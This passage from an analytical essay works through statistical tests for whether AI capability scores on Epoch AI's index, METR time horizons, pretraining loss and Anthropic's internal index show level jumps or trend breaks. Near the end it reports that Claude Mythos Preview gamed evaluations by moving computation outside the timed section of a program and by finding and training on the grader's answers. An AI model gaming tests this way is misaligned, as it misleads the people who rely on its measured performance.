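GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, which is 2.3 points above the trend line. That is just outside the 90% interval, which ends at 161.65, but inside the 95% interval, which has a half-width of 2.8 points. The trend line rises 1.12 points a month and reaches 161.71 in late June, so GPT-5.5 Pro was about two months ahead of trend.

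The result changes little with the edition of the data. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3. The trend line fitted to that table rises 13.1 points a year, with a scatter of 0.96, and predicts 159.1. The score is 2.2 points above the prediction, again just outside the 90% half-width (2.0) and inside the 95% one (2.5).

### Repeating the test on other records

A method that gives sensible intervals should also have predicted other records well. Each prediction in the table uses only the records before the model being predicted. All the scores come from the September 2026 edition, so an analyst working at the time would have had slightly different figures.

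| Record | Predicted | Actual | Excess | 90% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.5 | 150.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 155.1 | +1.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | 158.6 | +1.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.8 | 162.5 | +0.7 | 2.5 |

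Seven of the eight scores are inside their 90% intervals, about as many as expected. GPT-5 Pro's score was as far from its prediction as GPT-5.5 Pro's, but in the other direction, and its interval was wider because the line was fitted to only six records.

Even if progress is perfectly steady, one record in 20 should land above its 90% interval. Among eight records, the chance that at least one does so is about 34%. An analyst who tests every record and writes only about the exceptions will therefore report jumps that never happened.

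### How the start date changes the result

The next table repeats the test for GPT-5.5 Pro with four different starting points.

| First record in the series | Records | Rise per year | Predicted | Excess | 90% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 16 | 13.2 | 158.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 11 | 13.4 | 159.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 10 | 12.7 | 159.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
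| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 | 15.4 | 160.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 Pro is outside the interval if the series starts with o1-mini or o1, and inside it if the series starts with GPT-4 or GPT-5. Starting with GPT-4 is the least convincing choice. A single straight line doesn't fit both the slow progress of 2023 and the faster progress since, so the scatter grows to 3.3 points and the test could miss a real jump of 5 points. Starting with GPT-5 is easier to defend, but six records are too few to estimate the slope well.

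The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Four of the 11 records belong to "pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computing per answer. The standard GPT-5.5 is 0.9 points above a line through only the earlier standard versions (o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). That is within the 90% interval of ±1.4 points and so unremarkable, although a line through five models is weak evidence.

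### What the simple interval leaves out

The formula treats the next score as equally likely to fall above or below the line, but a record has to beat the previous one, which was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.55. Based on the fitted line and scatter, a model released on 23 April had about a 26% chance of scoring below that and so not entering the series. Excluding those cases raises the upper end of the 90% interval from 161.65 to about 161.9, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71 inside the interval.

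The formula also assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. If the records around one date were all too high for the same reason, perhaps because a group of new benchmarks suited them, the line would be less certain than it looks. There is no sign of this here, since neighbouring records' distances from the line have a correlation of about −0.3, but 11 points are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

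Some errors affect all recent scores together, so they don't add to the scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI's published intervals imply a typical standard error of about 1.3 points for the 11 scores. That is larger than the total scatter of 1.07 points, which should also include real differences between models. The most likely explanations are that the models share part of their error, that the published intervals are too wide, or that the records happened to fall unusually close to the line.

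The new score may also be less certain than the old ones. GPT-5.5 Pro's standard error is about 1.8 points. If the additional error is specific to this model, its 90% prediction interval widens from ±2.3 to roughly ±3.2 points, and its excess over the trend is no longer unusual.

Epoch AI's prediction band allows for measurement error directly. To build it, Epoch AI recalculates the index on 500 resampled versions of the data, fits a trend line to each, adds the scatter around that line, and takes the middle 90% of the results. For 23 April 2026 the band runs from 157.2 to 164.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score is well inside it.

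However, Epoch AI fitted the line to 13 records that include GPT-5.5 Pro itself and Claude Fable 5, so the band isn't an independent test of GPT-5.5 Pro. Including those two raises the line to 160.1 on that date and cuts the excess from 2.3 points to 1.6. The band's formula also has no separate term for the uncertainty of a line fitted to only 13 records. Making the usual correction would widen the part of the band due to scatter by about 17% for a model released in early September 2026.

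### How well the slope is known

The slope of the 11-record line has a 90% interval from 12.1 to 14.8 points a year. Adding GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 raises the slope to 14 points a year, the same as Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024.

Ho and colleagues found a similar rate using older data, over a period that began before reasoning models. Their frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the slope was 0.54, with a range of 0.43 to 0.64. At about 24 ECI points per unit, the two slopes are 13.1 and 12.9 points a year. The rate therefore doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark, although this test can't detect a bias that most of them share.

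Uncertainty in the slope matters more as the forecast gets longer. The 90% half-width is 2.3 points seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and grows to 2.9 points after a year, even if the line remains straight.

The slope also affects the conversion from points to months. The effect is small for GPT-5.5 Pro, whose 2.3 points equal 2.6 months at the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval and 1.7 months at the high end. But the conversion is unreliable when progress has been slow. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five records rose by only 2.3 points a year. A line through them predicts 129.2 for o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The 7.4-point difference exceeds the 95% half-width of 4.9, so the test can detect a large departure from the trend even with only five records.

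However, o1-mini's lead is hard to state in months. Its 7.4-point lead equals 39 months of progress at the old rate but only about six months at the rate since September 2024. The 90% interval for the old slope includes zero, which would make the lead in months infinite. Reports of months ahead should therefore also give the lead in points and the slope used to convert it.

### Shrinking the excess

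Like a lead over the previous best, a lead over the trend is probably partly luck. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the measured excess towards the trend:

estimated true excess = measured excess × real variance / total variance

The real variance describes how much models' true abilities vary around the trend line. The total variance also includes measurement error and uncertainty about the line. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the total is 1.54, the square of the prediction's standard error of 1.24. Uncertainty about the line accounts for 0.39 of this, and scatter around the line accounts for the other 1.15. Nobody knows exactly how much of the scatter is real variation and how much is measurement error, so the table shows three possibilities.

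| Share of scatter that is real | Estimated true excess | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 points | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.3 points | 1.2 |

If half of the scatter is real, the 90% credible interval for the true excess runs from −0.1 to 1.9 points. Although the observed excess was just outside the 90% prediction interval, the estimated true lead is about three weeks, and there may be no lead.

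This correction leaves little room for occasional large jumps, because it treats true abilities as varying around the trend by about a point. It would therefore shrink a real jump of 5 points far too much. A fairer version allows for both ordinary records and rare jumps. Suppose one record in 20 comes with a 4-point jump in level and the others have no true excess. With the same standard error of 1.24 points, a measured excess of 2.3 points raises the probability of a jump from 5% to only about 11%, while a measured excess of 4 points would raise it to about 90%.

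The result depends on how common jumps are, and a few years of records aren't enough to establish that. But the calculation shows why small excesses over the trend deserve more scepticism than large ones. GPT-5.5 Pro was probably somewhat better than the trend, but its score is weak evidence of a level jump.

### A jump in one domain

A model can be close to the trend overall but far ahead of it at one kind of task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified version of the ECI method. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a straight trend line starting in early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

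GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the general ECI, which is 0.7 points below the line through the 11 earlier records, or about three weeks behind trend. The two results are compatible because a general index combines many kinds of tasks. Suppose an index has 50 equally informative benchmarks, five of them on cybersecurity. A model that performs 10 points above its usual level on those five gains only 1 point overall, less than a month of progress at the frontier's recent rate. Slightly weaker results across the other 45 could cancel that gain.

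Models' strengths vary in other domains too. GPT-6 Astra leads on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on the software engineering index, three points ahead of Astra (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI has found the same strength in software engineering in most generations of Claude models.

GPT-5.5's confidence interval on the cyber index excludes zero, which is good evidence that the model is above the trend line. But about half of all models in a fitted series are above the line, so this alone doesn't make GPT-5.5 unusual. The case for a level jump is stronger for Mythos Preview, because even the low end of its interval is 3 months ahead of trend.

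The measured gap also depends on the version of the model and the choice of tests. Epoch AI notes that some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the two were very close. The later version, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used tests that both models had nearly saturated. Much of the later version's lead comes from tests that still left room for higher scores, including the new ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

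Choosing benchmarks after a model's release can bias the comparison, but older benchmarks that the model has saturated can't measure its lead. Searching many domains for one where the model scores far above the trend can also mislead, because about one in 20 domains with no change in trend will land above the 90% prediction interval by chance. Epoch AI had a better reason to look at cybersecurity, because Anthropic had already claimed a leap there.

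Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym gives models 898 known software weaknesses and counts how many they can use to run code of their choice. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the weaknesses allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeds on 32.5% of the weaknesses therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results, so the choice of 65% probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead.

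Even within cybersecurity, the jump may be limited to one skill. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence is less clear for finding unknown weaknesses. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase may reflect more searching as well as better searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received Mythos Preview's findings, and only one was a real weakness, of low severity.

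## Testing whether the trend itself has changed

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on the cyber index measures how far one model stood above a trend line, but not whether the trend has become steeper. To find out, an analyst needs later scores and has to test whether a single rate of progress fits the whole series or the rate changed at some date.

### Fitting a line that bends

The simplest test fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which statisticians call a piecewise linear fit:

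score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the date in years and k is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before k, so the score rises by b points a year before k and b + c points a year after it. The slope ratio is (b + c) / b, which Anthropic also tracks for its own models.

If the analyst knows the breakpoint in advance, least squares gives the other three numbers directly. If not, she has to search for it. Epoch AI fitted the bent line for each of 5,000 possible dates and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. It left out dates near either end of the series, where too few records would remain on one side to estimate a slope.

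The series had 17 records from December 2021 to November 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

The estimated breakpoint date is less precise than it looks, because moving it by a few weeks usually changes the fit very little, especially when the two slopes are similar. When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the search, the 90% interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

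### Why the search produces false breaks

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because its bend can be zero. The analyst therefore needs the p-value, which is the probability that steady progress with ordinary scatter would produce an improvement in fit at least as large as the one she found.

In Epoch AI's data, putting the bend at 8 April 2024 reduces the sum of squared errors by 42%. If somebody had named that date in advance, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.007. But the search chose the date because it reduced the error most. After correcting for the search, and assuming evenly spaced records with independent errors, the p-value is about 0.04, which is still some evidence of a break, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.007 would be.

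An analyst might search for the best break date and then apply the usual 5% limit as if she had chosen that date in advance. The same correction shows that, with 17 records, she would find a "significant" break roughly one time in five even when progress was steady.

### Choosing a model with BIC

Another approach charges each description of the data for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula

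BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + p × ln(n)

where n is the number of records, p is the number of parameters the fit can adjust, and the model with the lower score wins. With 17 records, each parameter costs 2.8. The bent line has two more than the straight line (the breakpoint and the change in slope), so it has to improve the first term by more than 5.7. It improves it by 9.2. Epoch AI reports a BIC of 47.0 for the bent line and 50.4 for the straight one.

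Epoch AI converts this gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. An analyst who gave the bent line a 50% probability beforehand would now give it 85%, and one who gave it 10% would now give it 39%.

BIC penalizes the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although searching for its location gives the model more freedom to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does. If the breakpoint counted as three parameters, the straight line would have the better BIC by about 2.3.

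Epoch AI also drew 2,000 resampled series, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This shows the result doesn't depend on one or two records, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate, because every resample comes from the same history, including any bend that arose by chance. To find that rate, the analyst has to run the search on data with no break.

### What an alarm is worth

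Ho and colleagues did this with simulated data. In their example settings, 600 simulated models appear over ten years and 30 benchmarks get harder at a steady pace. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the program keeps only scores between 5% and 95%. It then estimates the models' capabilities from those scores, as it would with real data. Finally, it fits a bent line to the frontier models and flags a change if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

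With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, fourfold and eightfold accelerations were not detected much faster than a doubling.

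Detecting a change in real data would probably take longer, because the simulated models all follow the frontier trend closely, while most real releases are well below the frontier. At the recent pace, only about two new records appear in three months.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. One likely cause is that the slope after a late breakpoint is estimated from very few scores. Suppose the true rate is 14 points a year and each record differs from the trend line by about 1.07 points, as the recent ones did. A line through two records seven weeks apart will then rise at more than double the true rate about 11% of the time.

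The value of an alarm also depends on how common accelerations are. Suppose one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method finds 90% of them. Among 100 periods, it will find 9 real accelerations and raise about 34 false alarms (38% of the 90 periods without an acceleration). Only 9 of the roughly 43 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 21%.

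| False-alarm rate | Probability of a real acceleration after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 54% | 16% |
| 38% | 21% |
| 14% | 42% |
| 5% | 67% |

The analyst learns more when the method raises no alarm. Under the same assumptions, the probability of an acceleration then falls from 10% to about 2%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations that need more investigation. They call it ad hoc and expect methods from time-series analysis and sequential testing to do better.

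### Methods that control false alarms

The most direct improvement is to choose the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates thousands of series with steady progress and realistic scatter, runs the whole search on each, and notes the largest slope ratio. If 5% of the series produce a ratio above 3, a threshold of 3 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The simulation has to include every choice she makes with the real data, such as keeping only record scores.

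A threshold meant for one test is too lenient if an analyst repeats the test whenever a new model comes out. Testing accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests adjust for the repeated checks.

Engineers have long used one of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), to notice when a production process drifts. On the invented index from the first section, records normally rise by 2 points, and the analyst wants to know whether they have started to rise by 5. She subtracts 3.5 (halfway between the two) from each new gain and adds the result to a running total, which she resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. After a trend break, gains of 5, 5 and 5 bring the total to 1.5, 3 and 4.5. After a level jump, gains of 5, 2 and 2 bring it to 1.5, 0 and 0. If the alarm level is 4, the trend break sets off the alarm at the third record,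 while the level jump doesn't set it off at all. She again uses simulations to set the alarm level, for example so that steady progress causes one false alarm in ten years. A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones.

Another sequential test works like a bet against steady progress. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, a record appears every seven weeks, and scores vary around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the pace doubles on a date the analyst named in advance, the next three records should be about 1.9, 3.8 and 5.7 points above the old trend line.

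She starts with a stake of 1. At each record, she multiplies it by the score's probability under the doubled pace divided by its probability under the old pace. If the records are 2, 3 and 6 points above the line, her stake grows to 1.6, then 4.7, then about 400. Under steady progress the bet is fair, so the chance that her stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often she checks. In this example, her stake passes 20 at the third record, 21 weeks after the break.

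If she doesn't know when a break might come, she can divide her stake equally among ten possible dates. Even if the other nine bets lost everything, she would still have about 40. But the 5% limit holds only if she has described steady progress correctly. False alarms will be more common if scores vary more than she assumed or if neighbouring scores share errors.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran their search on real data. It found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before it and 0.689 (about 16 points) after. The ratio of the slopes was 1.95, just under their threshold of 2, so the method did not flag the change. A threshold of 1.9 would have flagged it, and the choice between 1.9 and 2 is arbitrary.

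Epoch AI's later figures of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year are very similar to those in the first result, but they don't confirm it independently, because both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data and nearly the same method.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on three old models. Epoch AI's series begins with Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which score between 104 and 110. GPT-3.5 then reaches 118.6 in March 2022, only about three months after Gopher, so including the first three models makes progress before 2024 look much faster and the acceleration smaller. Those three scores are very uncertain, with 90% intervals 27 to 33 points wide, and the public index leaves out all models from before 2023. Without the three models, the bent line rises by about 4 points a year before March 2024 and by about 16 afterwards.

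Dropping the three also strengthens the evidence for a break. The bent line's BIC advantage grows from 3.4 to about 21, far more than the search for a breakpoint could explain. So the frontier almost certainly sped up in 2024, but whether its pace doubled or quadrupled depends on how fast it was rising before, which is much harder to establish.

Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress mainly to reasoning models. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. An analyst who extended the old trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, about five months after the estimated breakpoint. Either something else started the acceleration, or the estimated breakpoint is too early.

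### One break or two separate lines

The two segments of a bent line must meet, so the line can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as a faster rate of improvement, the fitted line would have to steepen early to reach the new level in time. Fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning avoids this problem, because the line for reasoning models can start higher than the other line ended.

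The table compares both descriptions, fitted to the record scores in Epoch AI's published data. The jump is the gap between the two lines when o1-mini came out in September 2024.

| Records | Description | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | One break | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | None |
| All 17 | Separate lines | 8.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
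| 14, from GPT-3.5 | One break | 4.1 | 15.9 | 3.9 | None |
| 14, from GPT-3.5 | Separate lines | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

Both descriptions have four adjustable parameters. The separate lines fit slightly better in each case, but the difference in BIC is less than 2, which is too small to decide between them. The frontier may have had a pure trend break in spring 2024, or a smaller trend break together with a level jump in September.

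Models that never held the record help to choose between these accounts. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, in April 2025, and it scored 137.4. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out two days later and scored 146.8. The gap of more than 9 points is hard to explain by release date alone, and fits better with reasoning and non-reasoning models following separate trend lines.

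### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fits eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It compares the curves using four ways of choosing the data, from record-holders only to interpolated daily values, and its main conclusions hold for all four.

| Curve | What happens to the rate of progress |
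|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Differs between reasoning and other models |
| Piecewise linear | Changes once, or not at all if BIC prefers a straight line |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

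Epoch AI judges the curves by how well they predict scores that weren't used to fit them, which guards against choosing a complicated curve that follows past scores closely but predicts badly. For the ECI, it fits each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicts the later scores, adds one more observation, and repeats. Epoch AI chose the main measure, the typical error up to six months ahead, before running the comparison.

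Epoch AI finds strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index has sped up, compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Across the three measures, the best fit uses separate trends for reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-off gain and then improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models, so the change was both a level jump and a trend break.

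However, the split's good record partly reflects hindsight. Epoch AI tested a separate line for reasoning models because of what happened later, and nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to draw one. The fit also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from those of the computing power used per answer, because developers increased both at about the same time.

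Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing observations one at a time, or a tenth of the daily values at a time. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. So many curves qualified that Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

The choice of trend model hardly affects short forecasts but matters a great deal for long ones. A frontier that keeps rising at 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months and 28 in two years. If the rate itself grows by 30% a year, the gains are about 7.5 and 37. The difference is about 9 points after two years but only half a point after six months. Half a point is well within the scatter of individual models, so we can barely tell the two trends apart using six-month predictions.

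WeirdML was the exception, with scores that were best fitted by a single straight line. Its models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI thinks recent training has neglected. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement learning. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

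### Do time horizons confirm the break?

A break that appears in two independent measures is more convincing than a break in one. If an alarm has a 38% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, one alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to 21%. Alarms from two measures with independent errors raise it to 38%. If the same flaw affects both measures, the second alarm may add nothing.

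Epoch AI applied the same search to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. METR had suggested that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, which Ho and colleagues convert to a ratio of 1.75. If five ECI points roughly equal one doubling, Epoch AI's rates before and after April 2024 correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, so the ECI and the time horizons seem to agree well.

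However, the two series aren't fully independent. They cover many of the same models, so both would steepen if several strong models came out close together by chance. Both also test programming heavily. If developers began to train models harder on programming in 2024, both series would steepen even if other abilities improved at the old pace.

The way researchers choose tests could also distort both measures in the same way. They tend to pick tasks that current models can't yet do but might soon. Developers then work on those tasks, so scores may rise quickly on whatever kind of test is new. Each measure also has to put easy tasks, which separate old models, and hard tasks, which separate new ones, on a single scale. If this stretched the upper part of the scale, steady progress would appear to speed up when models reached that part.

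This last error is less likely to have produced a break in both series at nearly the same time. METR rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take skilled people, while the ECI rates the difficulty of benchmarks by how models score on them, so the two joins would have to go wrong in the same way. The agreement is therefore good evidence against a fault in either scale alone, but much weaker evidence that AI started improving faster at everything.

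### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that uses no benchmark tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well OpenAI's models predict text kept out of their training, which was the company's own code.

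The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%, and a recent model that began producing important mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47%.

METR fitted a bent line to the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the breakpoint in February 2026. Before that date, the loss fell by about 0.022 per year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast.

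The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was close to zero. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone equals 3.6 years of progress at that rate. According to the blog thezvi, the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Because the earlier rate is so low, small changes to it have a large effect on the ratio, which would be about 5 if the true rate were 0.03 a year and about 10 if it were 0.015.

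The blog thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the set of test text is small. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may also affect the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for this.

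A change of tokenizer could hide progress. Suppose a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text on average and is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the text as well as before has a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.90. If the model also improved by 10%, its loss would stay at 0.90. This could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall in loss in 2026 unless the tokenizer or the test text changed again then. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would correct for the change of tokenizer.

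Even an accurate curve would be hard to translate into capability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

The series neither confirms nor counts against the acceleration of 2024. Teaching a model to reason before answering greatly improves its benchmark scores but doesn't reduce its pretraining loss. If most of the progress in those years came from training after pretraining, we would expect a flat loss and a fast-rising ECI.

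The break of February 2026 also wasn't clearly visible in the ECI by early September. If the index's rate of increase had only doubled in February, the frontier would have been about 8 points above the old trend by then, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was less than 2 points above Epoch AI's line. Lower loss may have only a modest effect on benchmark scores, or gains from later training may have slowed at the same time.

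OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI systems doing research. If that is right, the rate could drop back once those investments have had their full effect, and the break would turn out to be a large level jump spread over several models.

Curves from other developers could help show whether the change extends beyond OpenAI. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, but one model can't show a trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Steady progress would produce a falling curve too, so Anthropic's curve would support an industry-wide break only if it also steepened in early 2026.

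## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes Anthropic's tests, puts its general capability well above the trend of earlier Claude models. Some readers saw this as the start of faster progress, while others saw a one-time gain from a larger model, or a record that looks big only on Anthropic's own scale.

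### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It applies Epoch AI's method to a combination of Epoch AI's data and Anthropic's own, covering about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The public index uses 59 benchmarks. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's figures without the internal results.

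AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores, even though the numbers look similar. Only a few models and benchmarks connect Anthropic's results to the public ones. If that connection were wrong by 3 points, all Claude models would look 3 points too strong or too weak next to other companies' models, while the gaps between Claude models would barely change. The AECI is therefore more reliable for comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, than with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

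Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It used the tests that it regularly tracks, and a company tends to track the skills it is working on. An index with many programming tests would favour Claude models, but a constant bias wouldn't create a jump. A false jump would occur only if a new model were more lopsided than its predecessors towards the skills that the benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows Claude models becoming less lopsided in mathematics, where Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

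### Whether the tests were alike

Anthropic ran the internal tests on its own models, which removes many differences between testers, but the choice of harness can still distort a comparison. The same system card reports a separate set of AI research tasks, including one in which the model has to make a low-level program run faster. Mythos Preview sped the program up 399 times and Opus 4.6 sped it up 190 times in the same standard harness, but Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental harness. Mythos Preview therefore looks about twice as good when the harnesses match, and slightly worse when each model's best published figure is used.

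Anthropic also found that a bug had limited Opus 4.6 to a context of 200,000 tokens instead of the million it could handle, and reran those tests. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the answers that the grader used and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the flagged runs and had people check the best scores.

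Without the internal data, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these checks for the hundreds of benchmarks in the AECI. But Anthropic reports that its result was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models.

### Too few hard benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the few harder ones largely determine its score. Anthropic describes the error bars as "quite large".

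The true uncertainty may be even larger. To draw the error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results vary less than results from two fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread between 80% samples is half the standard error. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the bars show about half the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks. With 100 refits, each end of a bar also depends on only two or three results.

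Even so, Mythos Preview almost certainly beat Anthropic's previous best. On the company's chart, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. If each score had a standard error of 3 points and the errors were independent, the 8-point lead would be 1.9 times its standard error. The comparison should be more precise than that because the two models share benchmarks.

### Five months above the old line

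Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so a higher score was to be expected. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits a straight line to the company's eight record scores up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

Whether 5.8 points is unusual depends on how widely the earlier records scatter. If they were evenly spaced over two years and scattered as little as the public records did, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points, the 95% prediction interval would extend 3.2 points on either side of the line, and Mythos Preview would be far outside it. But Mythos Preview's score is less certain than the earlier ones. If that uncertainty adds a standard error of 2 points, slightly more than GPT-5.5 Pro had on the public index, the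 interval extends 5.9 points on either side and just includes the score.

The extra error also makes a level jump less likely. Suppose, as in the GPT-5.5 Pro example, that one record in 20 comes with a jump of 4 points and the rest have no true excess. The measured 5.8 points would then make a jump more than 99% likely without the extra error, but about 43% likely with it. The case for a jump is much stronger than it was for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it depends on a measurement error that outsiders can't estimate well.

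### One model, two slope ratios

Anthropic also fitted lines with a single break in slope to its records, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The table gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios, in AECI points a year.

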